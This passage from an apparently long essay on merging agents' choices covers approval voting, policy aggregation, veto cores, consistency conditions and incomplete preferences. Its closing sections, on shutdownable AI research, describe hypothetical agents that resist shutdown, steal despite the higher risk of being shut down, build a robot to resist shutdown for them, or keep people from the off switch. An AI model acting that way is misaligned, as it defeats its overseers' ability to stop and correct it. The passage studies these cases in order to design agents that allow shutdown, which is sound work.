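Approval voting has no fixed quota. The merged agent accepts whichever options the most members accept, including ties. If any options are acceptable to every member, it accepts exactly those, as the unanimous coalition would. It always accepts something from a finite menu, and the options it accepts always meet the quota in Theorem 4.

The options that the most members accept may still have little support. If three members each accept a different option, all three options tie with one acceptance each, and the result is the union of what the members accept. A designer can require a minimum, such as acceptance by half the members, but the result may then be empty again.

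Approval voting also breaks contraction consistency, the requirement that an option accepted from a larger menu is still accepted from any smaller menu that contains it. Kretz and Puppe give an example with three members who each accept only their favourite from any menu. The first ranks x over y over z, the second y over x over z, and the third z over y over x. From the full menu, each option gets one acceptance, so the merged agent accepts all three. If z is removed, the third member switches to y. Then y has two acceptances and x has one, so the merged agent rejects x, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. Anyone who controls the menu could therefore make x acceptable by adding z.

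### Agreement on whole policies

So far the options have formed a finite list. When an agent acts repeatedly, each option may be a policy, which specifies the probability of each action in every situation. There are infinitely many policies, so *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) measures sets of them by volume rather than by counting.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states and each action affects the probabilities of the next state. The members face the same process but have different reward functions. Alamdari and colleagues represent a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A member's expected return is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the policies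 that give that member at least a certain return lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. A policy has a rank of 80% for a member if it is at least as good for that member as policies that make up 80% of the polytope's volume. Multiplying a member's rewards by a positive constant doesn't affect this rank.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, for every member. The proof uses the centroid, the polytope's centre of mass. By Grünbaum's theorem, any flat cut through the centroid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. So if each member rejects the worst 36% of policies, the centroid is still acceptable to all of them. This holds for any number of members, whereas 12 members choosing from a finite list can be sure of agreeing only if each rejects less than a twelfth of it.

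Policies permit more agreement because the agent can randomise between them. A variant of an example in the paper shows why the guarantee can't be higher. Suppose there is one state, with ten actions and ten members, and each member wants to avoid a different action. Every policy gives at least one action a probability of 10% or more. For the member that wants to avoid that action, the policy is better than at most 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of all policies. This upper bound approaches 1/e as the number of actions and members grows.

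A rank of 37% is a low standard, since a random policy may be very bad. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the highest rank that some policy reaches for every member at once. In effect, they widen all the choice sets until they overlap, and measure the widening by volume rather than in units of reward. If several policies reach that rank, they choose the one with the largest total return. The method protects each member's average return but doesn't give any member a veto over particular actions. A randomised policy can be good enough on average for a member and still occasionally do something that the member would never accept.

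Approval voting can be adapted in the same way. A member approves of a policy if its rank is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. If α is at most 1/e, at least one policy has every member's approval, and an algorithm can find one efficiently given a way to calculate volumes. If α is above 7/8, finding the winner is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Mixed-integer programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve it in practice.

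Alamdari and colleagues ran experiments in which an inspector could visit at most one of five warehouses at a time, and the members cared about different warehouses. They measured inequality between the members' returns with the Gini index, where 0 means complete equality. When each of five members cared about one warehouse, the index was 0.02 for the highest common rank, 0.08 for approval voting with α = 0.9, and 0.44 for the policy with the largest total reward, which almost ignored one member. Maximising the lowest return gave 0.29, because the members' rewards were on different scales. These figures are averages over ten small simulated problems, and Alamdari and colleagues say that the approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of agents, states and actions. They also warn that members might gain by misreporting their preferences.

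### Vetoes that leave something over

A designer can ration vetoes so that they never eliminate every option. In Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core, a group with 20% of the members can block about 20% of the options. According to Dong and colleagues, Moulin showed in 1981 that no rule can give every group more than its proportional share of veto power without sometimes leaving no options. Alamdari and colleagues apply the idea to policies. Each of the n members in turn removes its least preferred part of the remaining polytope, with a volume slightly less than 1/n of the original, so some policies always survive.

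The original veto core uses only rankings, so the surviving options may not be acceptable to anyone. Dong and colleagues give a case where nearly all the members accept nearly all the options, but the veto core selects one that nobody accepts. In their modified version, members can't help block an option they accept. This version still never returns an empty set, but it can include options with little support. In the kidney dataset, the least popular option it selected typically had the support of only 8% of voters.

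Another of their rules gives a group more power to block an option when fewer members accept that option. It lets 20 members out of 100 block a quarter of the options. The rule never accepts an option that fewer than half the members accept, so it returns nothing if no option reaches that threshold, and a designer who adopts it still needs a default.

Voting theorists have also looked for compromises between majorities and minorities. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a rule by Kızılkaya and Kempe that counts how many voters rank each option among their top k. The rule favours the majority when k is small and gives minorities more protection as k grows.

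Other researchers have applied these ideas to text, where the possible statements are too numerous to list. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that samples statements and voters and, with high probability, finds a statement approximately in the proportional veto core. It also proves that no algorithm can do this with substantially fewer queries. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using the policy that maximises the product of the members' utilities. In a test on a tree with three choices at each of four steps, no group of members could block this policy, however polarised their preferences. Maximising the sum of utilities produced a policy that groups could easily block once the members were polarised.

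## Whether the merged agent chooses consistently

Under approval voting, adding an option to the menu can make another option acceptable. The unanimous and unilateral coalitions don't have this fault if none of their members has it, but each can be inconsistent in another way. A unanimous coalition may start to accept an option when another option, which it had already rejected, is removed from the menu. A unilateral coalition may accept an option from every short menu but reject it from a long one.

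To compare choices from different menus, we keep the payoffs fixed and vary only the options on offer. Each member then has a choice function c, which takes a menu A and returns the set c(A) of options the member accepts. We apply the mergers as before, one menu at a time.

### Conditions on choice from menus

Choice theorists use four conditions to say whether an agent's choices from different menus fit together.

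- Contraction, or α: if the agent accepts an option from a menu, it also accepts it from any smaller menu that contains it. Formally, c(A ∪ B) ∩ A ⊆ c(A). The diner who always orders the second most expensive wine breaks α. From wines at 20, 30 and 40 euros the diner picks the one at 30, but rejects that wine when the one at 40 has run out.
- Expansion, or γ: if the agent accepts an option from each of two menus, it accepts it from the two menus combined. Formally, c(A) ∩ c(B) ⊆ c(A ∪ B). An agent that accepts the best two options on any menu breaks γ. It accepts the third-best option when only the best or only the second-best is alongside it, but not when both are.
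- The Aizerman condition: removing options that the agent rejects doesn't make it accept anything new. Formally, if c(A ∪ B) ⊆ A, then c(A) ⊆ c(A ∪ B). Suppose an engineer rejects a design whenever a test has shown that another design on the menu beats it. In tests, x beat y and y beat z, but nobody tested x against z. From all three, the engineer accepts only x. If y is no longer available, the engineer accepts both x and z.
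- Path independence: choosing in stages gives the same result as choosing all at once. Formally, c(A ∪ B) = c(c(A) ∪ B). The engineer breaks this too. Comparing x with y first leaves x, and comparing x with z then leaves both.

An agent is path-independent exactly when it satisfies α and the Aizerman condition. *Lattices of choice functions and consensus problems* (Monjardet and Raderanirina, 2004) calls α heredity, γ concordance and the Aizerman condition outcast.

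Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rationalizing Path-Independent Choice Rules* that a firm whose choices are not path independent may select different contracts depending on the order in which it reviews them, which leaves room for favouritism and manipulation. The firm signs every contract it selects, whereas an optimiser eventually takes only one of the options it accepts, but the order of review can cause the same problem for the optimiser's shortlist.

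Maximisers satisfy all four conditions. Fixed-choice agents and satisficers whose anchor doesn't change with the menu also satisfy them, although both may accept nothing from some menus. Member A from the opening example, which accepts any speed within 3 of the best available, satisfies all four too, even though no utility function describes it. A quantiliser violates α if it recalculates its top fraction for each menu. For example, a top-half quantiliser accepts the best two of four options, but rejects the second-best if only those two are available.

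### What each coalition keeps

The table shows what happens to each condition when every member satisfies it.

| Condition | Unanimous coalition | Unilateral coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction (α) | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Expansion (γ) | Keeps it | May lose it |
| Aizerman | May lose it | Keeps it |
| Path independence | May lose it | Keeps it |
| Accepting something from every menu | May lose it | Keeps it |

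Both coalitions satisfy α. If every member accepts x from a menu, every member also accepts it from any subset of that menu that contains x, and the same holds with "some member" in place of "every member". The unanimous coalition also satisfies γ. If it accepts x from menus A and B, every member accepts x from both, and therefore from A ∪ B. This argument fails for the unilateral coalition, because one member may accept x only from A and another only from B.

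In Kretz and Puppe's example, one maximiser ranks a over b over c, and another ranks c over b over a. The maximisers' unilateral coalition accepts b from {a, b}, because the second maximiser prefers it to a, and from {b, c}, because the first prefers it to c. From {a, b, c} it accepts only a and c, because b, the compromise, is neither maximiser's favourite.

For the Aizerman condition, suppose that everything the unilateral coalition chooses from A ∪ B lies in A. The same is then true of each member, so each member's choices from A are among its choices from A ∪ B. The coalition's choices from A are therefore among its own choices from A ∪ B. Hence the unilateral coalition also keeps path independence. In *Mathematics of Plott choice functions*, Danilov and Koshevoy (2003) describe this result as well known and add that the intersection of two path-independent functions may not be path-independent.

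We can see how the intersection fails by dividing the engineer's tests between two engineers. One has seen only x beat y, and the other has seen only y beat z. From all three designs, the first accepts {x, z} and the second accepts {x, y}, so they agree only on x. Without y, neither objects to x or z, so their unanimous coalition accepts both. Each engineer is path-independent, but together they behave like the single engineer who had seen both tests. Anyone who wants z accepted can achieve this by withdrawing y.

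Worse, disagreement can lead a unanimous coalition to accept an option that all its members rank last. Suppose one maximiser ranks x over y over z and another ranks y over x over z. Given all three options, they agree on no choice. But if a designer first runs the merger on {x, y}, gets nothing, and then runs it on whatever is left plus z, the only option is z, and the coalition accepts it. A system that works through options in batches should therefore not treat an empty result as if the batch had contained no options.

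Danilov and Koshevoy's work suggests repairing the inconsistency by replacing the intersection with the largest path-independent choice function that fits inside it. For the two engineers, this function is the maximiser that ranks x over y over z, which amounts to inferring from the two tests that x is better than z. But the repair can be far worse than the inconsistency it removes. For the two maximisers who disagree about x and y, the only such function accepts nothing from any menu, even one that contains x alone.

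Using a default option when the intersection is empty can make the merged agent violate α. Suppose the default s is always on the menu, one maximiser prefers x to y, the other prefers y to x, and both rank s last. From {x, y, s} they have no shared choice, so the merged agent takes s. From {x, s} they both choose x, so it rejects s. If s means doing nothing, someone who wants the agent to do nothing can add an option that divides the members. If the designer instead adds s to every choice set, the choice sets satisfy α again, but if the tie-break uses s only as a last resort, the agent's actual choices still violate α in the same way.

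These conditions also determine how much testing a merged agent needs. Under α, an agent that rejects a dangerous option when the only alternative is s will reject it from every menu that contains s, so one test covers many menus. If the agent also satisfies γ, its choices from pairs determine all its other choices, because it accepts an option from a menu exactly when it accepts that option against each rival on the menu. With 20 options, there are 190 pairs and over a million menus. If pairs determine each member's choices, they also determine a unanimous coalition's choices, even if the coalition sometimes accepts nothing. The same may not be true of a unilateral coalition. In Kretz and Puppe's example, testing only pairs would not reveal that the coalition ever rejects b.

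### Reading an agent as a unilateral coalition

Maximisers are path-independent, and unions preserve path independence, so every unilateral coalition of maximisers is path-independent. Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski announced the converse in 1981. If a path-independent agent accepts something from every non-empty menu, it chooses as a unilateral coalition of maximisers with strict rankings would, accepting an option exactly when it ranks highest on the menu in at least one of their rankings.

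For finitely many options, one can construct the members directly. Suppose the agent accepts x from the menu A, and build a ranking of all the options from the top down. As long as the agent accepts something outside A from the options that remain, rank that option next and remove it. Eventually, everything the agent accepts from the remaining options lies in A. By the Aizerman condition, the agent then accepts x from these options, so rank x next and remove it. Rank the rest by repeatedly taking any option the agent accepts from those left.

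The agent accepts whatever this ranking puts first on a given menu, by α, because it accepts that option from a set containing the whole menu. The ranking puts x first on A because everything above x lies outside A. Repeating the construction for each menu and each accepted option gives every member needed. In the example with a, b and c, the coalition accepts b from {a, b}. For that choice, the construction ranks c first, then b, then a, which is the second maximiser's ranking.

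Danilov and Koshevoy extended the theorem to agents that sometimes accept nothing. Each member may rank only some of the options, and accepts nothing from a menu that contains none of the options it ranks.

The theorem lets us describe the agent as a coalition of maximisers, but it doesn't show that the members exist as separate parts. Member A is a single agent with a coarse measure of speed. Faced with options a, c and d, whose speeds are 10, 7 and 4, it behaves exactly like a coalition of two maximisers, one ranking c over a over d and the other a over d over c, though nothing inside A has either ranking. The description still has some content, because an agent that breaks α or the Aizerman condition can't be a unilateral coalition of maximisers with fixed rankings. The wine diner and the engineer who has seen both tests are examples of such agents.

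A coalition's choices may not reveal its members' rankings, even when the members are real. In an example from Kopylov's preliminary draft *Minimal Rationalizations* (2019), a coalition whose two members have the rankings abcd and badc accepts the same options from every menu as one whose members have the rankings abdc and bacd. An observer can tell that the members disagree about a and b and about c and d, but not whether the member that prefers a to b also prefers c to d.

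Aizerman and Malishevski's method finds every ranking that is compatible with the agent's choices. If the agent is a coalition of two members with exactly opposite rankings of 20 options, there are 524,288 such rankings. Kopylov looks instead for the smallest set of members that reproduces the agent's choices. If the agent is known to be path-independent, Kopylov's algorithm can check whether k members are enough, and find them if so, using only menus of at most k + 1 options. Detecting two members requires menus of up to three options, which for 20 options means 1,330 pairs and triples. Kopylov estimates that the calculation is feasible for ten members and about 20 options, or for four members and about 1,000.

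With two members, the smallest set is unique for at least 95% of the choice functions they can produce (288 of 294 with four options), and this share approaches 100% as the number of options grows. With three or more members, it is rarely unique. If the other members disagree about the two options that one member ranks lowest, that member can swap them without changing the coalition's choices. But the ambiguity tends to be confined to such details. The members' rankings of a fixed group of options within a much larger set are almost always uniquely determined.

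The number of members is a poor measure of internal conflict. An agent that accepts the best two of 20 options applies a very simple rule to a single ranking, but reproducing its choices takes 19 maximisers. If the agent accepts the best ten instead, reproducing its choices takes 92,378.

Real observers also see single choices, not choice sets. To handle this, Kopylov sets a minimum probability and finds the largest path-independent agent that accepts only options chosen at least that often. In one example, an agent offered a, b and c chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and it chooses c over d 90% of the time. With a minimum of 20%, the method finds two members, with the rankings acdb and bcda. The result depends on the minimum, which could cause the method to miss a member whose favourite is rarely chosen, and that member may matter most if its favourite is a disaster.

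### Which merging rules preserve consistency

Kretz and Puppe show that few other rules keep both α and γ and always accept something. They retain most of the conditions behind their result on quotas: the merged agent still judges each option only by which members accept it, never rejects an option for gaining support, copies its members when they are all identical, and accepts something from every finite menu. It no longer has to treat all members or all options alike, but it must satisfy the same consistency conditions as its members. The result assumes at least three options.

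They prove in Theorem 1 that if the consistency conditions are α and γ, the only such rule is a dictatorship, which always copies the same member's choices. This is still true if all the members are utility maximisers and the merged agent has to be one too. Kenneth Arrow began this line of work in 1951 with a similar theorem about combining people's rankings.

Theorem 2 drops α and requires only γ. If there are at least four options, one member still dictates the choice from every menu except the full set X. From X, the merged agent must accept everything the dictator accepts but may accept other options. Accepting them doesn't violate γ, because γ carries acceptance from smaller menus to larger ones and no menu is larger than X.

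Theorem 3 replaces γ with the Aizerman condition, so that the members and the merged agent are all path-independent. Each possible rule then takes the union of the choices of a fixed group of members. The group may have one member, which makes the rule a dictatorship, or include everyone, which makes it the unilateral coalition. Kretz and Puppe call these rules oligarchic. If each member is itself a coalition of maximisers, the merged agent is the coalition of all the maximisers in the group.

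Kretz and Puppe's terminology can confuse readers of Nardo's post. They call the union over all members the "unanimity rule", because the merged agent rejects an option only if every member rejects it. In Nardo's terms, this is a unilateral coalition.

When the consistency conditions are α and γ, or γ alone, the theorems exclude the unanimous coalition in Nardo's sense only because it can accept nothing. Theorem 3 excludes it for that reason and also because it can break the Aizerman condition even if it always accepts something, as the two engineers do. A designer can have α, γ and more than one influential member if the merged agent may sometimes accept nothing.

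The other way out is to drop the requirement that the agent judge each option separately. Kretz and Puppe call this independence condition "undoubtedly strong" and split it into two parts. The first requires the choice from a menu to depend only on what members accept from that menu, which they find natural because it limits the information the rule needs. The second requires that the merged agent's acceptance of an option not depend on what members think of the other options on the same menu, which they concede may go too far.

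Many sensible designs break this second part. For example, an agent might accept the options that all its members accept or, if there are none, every option that at least one member accepts. If only one of two members accepts x, the merged agent then accepts x only when the members agree on no other option. Approval voting also breaks the second part, as do rules that reject an option only when every member prefers the same alternative to it. The theorems don't count against such rules, but approval voting violates α, so giving up independence doesn't guarantee consistency.

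### Unanimity and weighted averages

The usual way to merge utility maximisers is to add up their utilities, with a weight for each member, and maximise the total. Let vᵢ(x) be member i's utility from option x in a given task, and let the weights wᵢ all be positive. If the members have at least one best option in common, then

⋂ argmax(vᵢ) = argmax(Σ wᵢvᵢ)

To prove this, let Mᵢ be the highest utility that member i can get. The total for any option is at most Σ wᵢMᵢ, and it reaches this bound only if every member gets its highest utility. A shared best option reaches the bound, so the options with the highest total are exactly the ones that are best for everyone. The weights must be positive because a member with zero weight could get less than its highest utility without lowering the total.

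Unanimity among pure maximisers therefore gives the same answer as averaging or no answer at all. It can still show whether the choice of weights matters. The weights make no difference if the optimisers share a best option. If they share none, no option is best under every set of positive weights, so the designer's choice of weights decides the outcome.

In the opening example, a speed-maximiser and a safety-maximiser agree on nothing. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of speed and safety chooses a (10, 1) if a unit of safety counts for less than 0.2 units of speed, b (9, 6) if it counts for between 0.2 and about 1.67, and d (4, 9) if it counts for more. No choice of weights leads it to choose c (7, 7), although no other option is at least as good on both counts. A 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of d gives an average of (7, 7.2), so an agent that cares only about averages has no reason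 to choose c. Someone who needs a speed and a safety of at least 7 every time would choose c.

A theorem supports averaging the optimisers' utilities. As Pivato and Tchouante (2024) recount, John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if individuals and a social planner all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects the individuals' unanimous preferences, then the planner's utility must be a weighted average of theirs. In a merger, the merged agent is the planner.

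AI researcher Richard Ngo's post *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that bargain with each other. Ngo objects that merging by weighted averages is too rigid. In his example, Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each extra slice is worth as much to them as the last. The merged agent gives all the cake to whoever's utility has more weight. With equal weights, it doesn't care how they divide the cake, so the slightest incentive could determine the split. No choice of weights makes it value an even split for its own sake.

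One reply is that Alice and Bob shouldn't mind. If they value every slice equally, each should accept a half chance of getting everything, especially if the merged agent gives the cake to whoever is easier to supply and so produces more cake overall. If extra slices are worth less and less to them, a weighted sum will usually divide the cake anyway. Ngo accepts these points for ideal bargainers, but doubts that real ones could rely on them. Whoever loses has a reason to back out, and neither can easily verify what the other wants.

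Replacing averages with a unanimous or unilateral coalition doesn't help if Alice and Bob remain maximisers. Alice accepts only the division that gives her everything, and Bob accepts only the one that gives him everything. Their unanimous coalition therefore accepts no division, and their unilateral coalition accepts those two divisions but none in between.

If Alice and Bob are instead satisficers who each accept any division that gives them at least half, their unanimous coalition accepts only the even split. The coalition satisfies α, γ and the Aizerman condition because each member applies a fixed standard, but it accepts nothing from a menu without the even split.

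This moves the bargaining to the standards themselves. If Bob would settle for 40% and Alice knows it, she can claim to need 60%, and the only division they both accept then gives her 60%. If she overestimates how much Bob will concede, they agree on nothing. Ngo prefers to fix this with a procedure that each member does best by following honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose.

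## Requiring agreement on comparisons instead of final choices

Alice and Bob can't agree on a division of the cake, but both would rather split it evenly than take a quarter each and throw the rest away. Members often agree that one option is better than another even when neither is anyone's favourite. A merged agent can use this agreement by rejecting an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it.

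Requiring agreement on comparisons takes more information than the two coalitions need. Each member has to compare every pair of options (15 pairs for six options) rather than report one choice set.

### Undominated options

One member maximises speed and another maximises safety, and they judge the six options from the opening example: a (10, 1), b (9, 6), c (7, 7), d (4, 9), e (2, 3) and s (0, 5). Their unanimous coalition accepts none of these options, but three more permissive rules each accept at least one.

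| The merged agent accepts an option if | Accepted options |
|---|---|
| it is best for at least one member | a, d |
| it has the highest weighted sum of speed and safety for some weights | a, b, d |
| it is undominated | a, b, c, d |

An option is undominated if no other option is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Economists call such options Pareto optimal. Here e and s are dominated because b, c and d are all faster and safer than both.

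Option c is undominated, although it never had the highest weighted sum in the previous section. Option b has a higher sum than c if a unit of safety is worth less than 2 units of speed, and d does if a unit of safety is worth more than 1.5, so at least one of them beats c whatever the weights. But b is less safe than c and d is slower, so neither is better for both members. Option c would be dominated only if a single alternative beat it whatever the weights.

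Philosophers draw the same distinction for an agent that doesn't know which probabilities to use. Isaac Levi called an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of the probability distributions the agent considers permissible. A more lenient rule, maximality, rejects an option only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every permissible distribution. If weights take the place of probability distributions, {a, b, d} is the E-admissible set and {a, b, c, d} is the maximal set.

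The analogy between one uncertain agent and a group has a mathematical basis. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau (2006) started from a standard set of axioms for expected utility and dropped the requirement that the agent can compare every pair of options. The remaining axioms describe an agent whose preferences correspond to a convex set of expected utilities, and who prefers x to y when every expected utility in the set is higher for x than for y.

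E-admissibility can violate expansion. Option c is best in {b, c} if safety has enough weight and best in {c, d} if speed does, but no weighting makes it best in {b, c, d}. Choosing the undominated options satisfies expansion, contraction and the Aizerman condition, and always accepts at least one option from a finite menu.

Unanimity about comparisons is a weak safety rule, however. The undominated options include option a, whose safety is 1, because the speed-maximiser will never agree that anything else is better. A single member can keep an option in but cannot exclude one. A designer who wants a firm prohibition has to remove the forbidden options first and then find the undominated options among the rest.

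### A committee that protects the status quo

Members get a veto over outcomes if the agent always has a current option and needs everyone's consent to leave it. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that accepts a change only if it doesn't lower any member's utility. In Wentworth's example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and another wants mushrooms. If the pizza already has one of these toppings, the committee won't swap it for the other.

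Suppose the speed-maximiser and the safety-maximiser form such a committee, and s is the current option. They will move from s to b, c or d, but the safety-maximiser will block a move to a. Once they have moved, every further change would make one of them worse off, so the committee stays there. If options are offered one at a time, the committee ends up with whichever of b, c and d is offered first, so whoever controls the order of offers determines the result.

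The starting point also matters. A committee that starts at a, which has a safety of 1, will never leave. If it starts at s, both members do better than they would in a unanimous coalition with s as its default, because that coalition would stay at s.

At each step, the committee is a unanimous coalition of satisficers that use the current option as their anchor. With s as the anchor, both satisficers accept {b, c, d, s}. If the committee moves to b, b becomes the new anchor and the only option they both accept. The anchor can rise on any member's scale but never fall, so every later option meets any minimum that the starting option meets.

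Wentworth claims that a committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is the fewest scales that can rank the options so that the agent prefers y to x exactly when y is higher on every scale. Wentworth's main real example is a financial market, which has no single utility function because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, and the traders won't all agree to redistribute it.

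Economists had studied similar behaviour in individuals. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Truman Bewley considered people who have a set of probability distributions and leave the status quo only for something better under all of them. Bewley called this inertia. Suppose an investor thinks the probability of rain is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A $10 bet on rain at even odds is worth between −$2 and $2 to the investor, and so is a bet against rain, so the investor takes neither. An extra $1 for taking either bet wouldn't change this, whereas someone who was indifferent would accept for an extra cent.

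Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the unilateral counterpart in *Justifiable Preferences* (2011). Their agent is willing to choose x over y if at least one of its probability distributions supports x, so it would take either bet on the rain. This rule makes little difference to a single choice from a full menu. Apart from ties, an option is undominated exactly when, for each alternative, at least one member supports the option over it, so both approaches give {a, b, c, d}.

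The difference appears when the agent makes a series of swaps. If a swap needs only one member's support, the speed-maximiser can move the agent from b to a, and the safety-maximiser can then move it from a to s. The agent ends up with s, even though both members prefer b.

### Shutdown and incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if it has no preference between two options and still has none after one of them is slightly improved. The status-quo committee and Bewley's investor are examples. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI agents that don't resist being shut down.

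Many goals give an agent a reason to keep running, because it can achieve more if nobody shuts it down. Several theorems make this precise, but *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out that they all assume complete preferences. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) suggested training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a whole course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown.

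In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers x to y if it always chooses x when offered the two, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. Wentworth's committee instead stays where it is when it has no preference.

It would be no use if the agent chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley's answer is that a competent agent never completely rules out any trajectory length. Resisting or allowing shutdown changes how likely each length is, and the agent can compare the two actions separately for each length. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips:

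| Action | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because that gives the agent one more paperclip however long it runs. We can think of each of the two possible run lengths as a committee member that cares only about what happens if the agent runs for that long. Both members prefer allowing shutdown, so the agent does too.

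The argument works only if resisting makes the agent lose something it values, such as the paperclip in the example. Thornley expects this to be true in almost every case, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goals. One exception is an agent that treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it expects to make 10 paperclips in two steps after resisting, the members disagree, and the agent may resist. Thornley replies that such an agent would put as little effort as possible into resisting, since success with less effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In the example, resisting with so little effort raises the chance of a second step from 10% to only 10.01%.

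Requiring agreement across lengths also leaves many ordinary decisions unsettled. Suppose an agent can earn $1 in the first step, or nothing in the first step and $3 in the second. The first plan is better if the agent runs for one step, and the second is better if it runs for two. Thornley therefore adds conditions that make the agent sum its expected utilities over the possible lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. With dollars as utilities, the first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. The agent now has complete preferences over the options it actually faces. In effect, it merges the lengths by a weighted sum, with weights that its actions can't change.

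Ignoring these probabilities can make the agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and either way it will earn another $100 if it keeps running. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99% and cuts the expected total from $100 to $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing gets it $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but argues that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

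### Whether the members would trade away their vetoes

Wentworth later decided that committees with vetoes are unstable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. This is possible whenever all members prefer y to x but disagree about how a third option compares with x and with y.

For example, suppose both members of the committee prefer option *b* to option *s* but disagree about how option *a* compares with either. The committee is equally likely to start at *s* or *a*, and then gets one offer, which is equally likely to be *s*, *a* or *b*. If each member can veto a move, the committee only ever moves from *s* to *b*. It ends at *a* with probability 1/2, at *s* with probability 1/3 and at *b* with probability 1/6.

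Suppose that, before they know the starting point, the safety-maximiser promises to allow moves from s to a, and the speed-maximiser promises to allow moves from a to b. The committee still ends at a with probability 1/2, but it now ends at b with probability 1/3 and at s with probability only 1/6. Average speed rises from 6.5 to 8, and average safety rises from about 3.2 to 3.3. Both members gain, and together they act like a single maximiser that ranks b over a over s. If the promises would change the probability of ending at a, the members could randomise which promises take effect to keep it the same.

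Wentworth and Lorell conclude that, unless someone finds a way around this argument, incomplete preferences can't be the basis for a safety property such as allowing shutdown. In exchange for slightly higher average safety, the members in the example now allow the committee to move from s, with a safety of 5, to a, with a safety of 1.

Whether the members should accept the deal depends on how they compare gambles. Whenever the promises change the outcome, the committee ends at a instead of s, or at b instead of a, and the members disagree about both changes. A rule that compares outcomes case by case therefore permits them to refuse. But the deal also moves some probability from s to b, and both members prefer b to s. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes,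 even if it has no preference in any single case. If they are right, the committee should accept.

Fixed rules that a designer has merged can't negotiate this deal themselves, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could shape the agent's preferences as the deal would. They present the argument as informal and list several gaps. For example, the members look ahead when they make the deal but not when they respond to offers, and they must have the same beliefs about which offers will come.

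Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences. An agent that chooses at random between options it can't compare might swap b for a and then a for s, which is worse than b. Petersen's rule prevents this by having the agent consider whole plans and never follow one that is worse than a plan available earlier. An agent that has swapped b for a will then refuse s. Petersen proves that agents following the rule avoid plans that are worse by their own preferences, even when the results of their choices are uncertain.

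Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually forces the agent to behave as if its preferences were complete. If the agent knows what choices it may face, Petersen argues, the set of plans it initially finds acceptable doesn't shrink as it carries one out. If unexpected options appear, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. If the options fall into groups and can be compared within each group but not between groups, at least one option from each group stays open to the agent.

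In the example with s, a and b, Petersen's rule would exclude the plan of using every veto, because the deal gives both members a higher average. It would still permit several other plans. For instance, if only the speed-maximiser gives up its veto on moving from a to b, average speed is about 6.3 and average safety is 4. Neither this plan nor the original deal is better for both members, so the agent still has no preference between them.

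In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth objected that this is the wrong kind of openness. The agent may have no preference between plans at the start, but once it picks one, it acts as if its preferences were complete. If the plan involves keeping people away from the off switch, the agent will do so. Petersen replied that the openness at the start stops the agent from caring how likely each length is, and that the rest depends on Thornley's other conditions. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that satisfied all of these conditions would behave.

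Wentworth worried that the agent might resist shutdown in situations where running longer was especially valuable and seek shutdown in others. Thornley concedes that this could happen if the agent can commit itself in advance. Suppose it is about to learn whether running for an extra step would earn it $3 or nothing. It could build a robot that will resist shutdown for it only if the answer is $3. In Thornley's example, this raises the agent's average earnings on long runs from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves its earnings on short runs unchanged, so the agent builds the robot. Without the robot, it would allow shutdown in either case, as long as resisting had a cost. Thornley argues that building such robots would also be costly, and that people could make it harder.

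### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that encourages agents to choose at random between trajectory lengths. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. In each game it collects coins on a grid, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin in round i is

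λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

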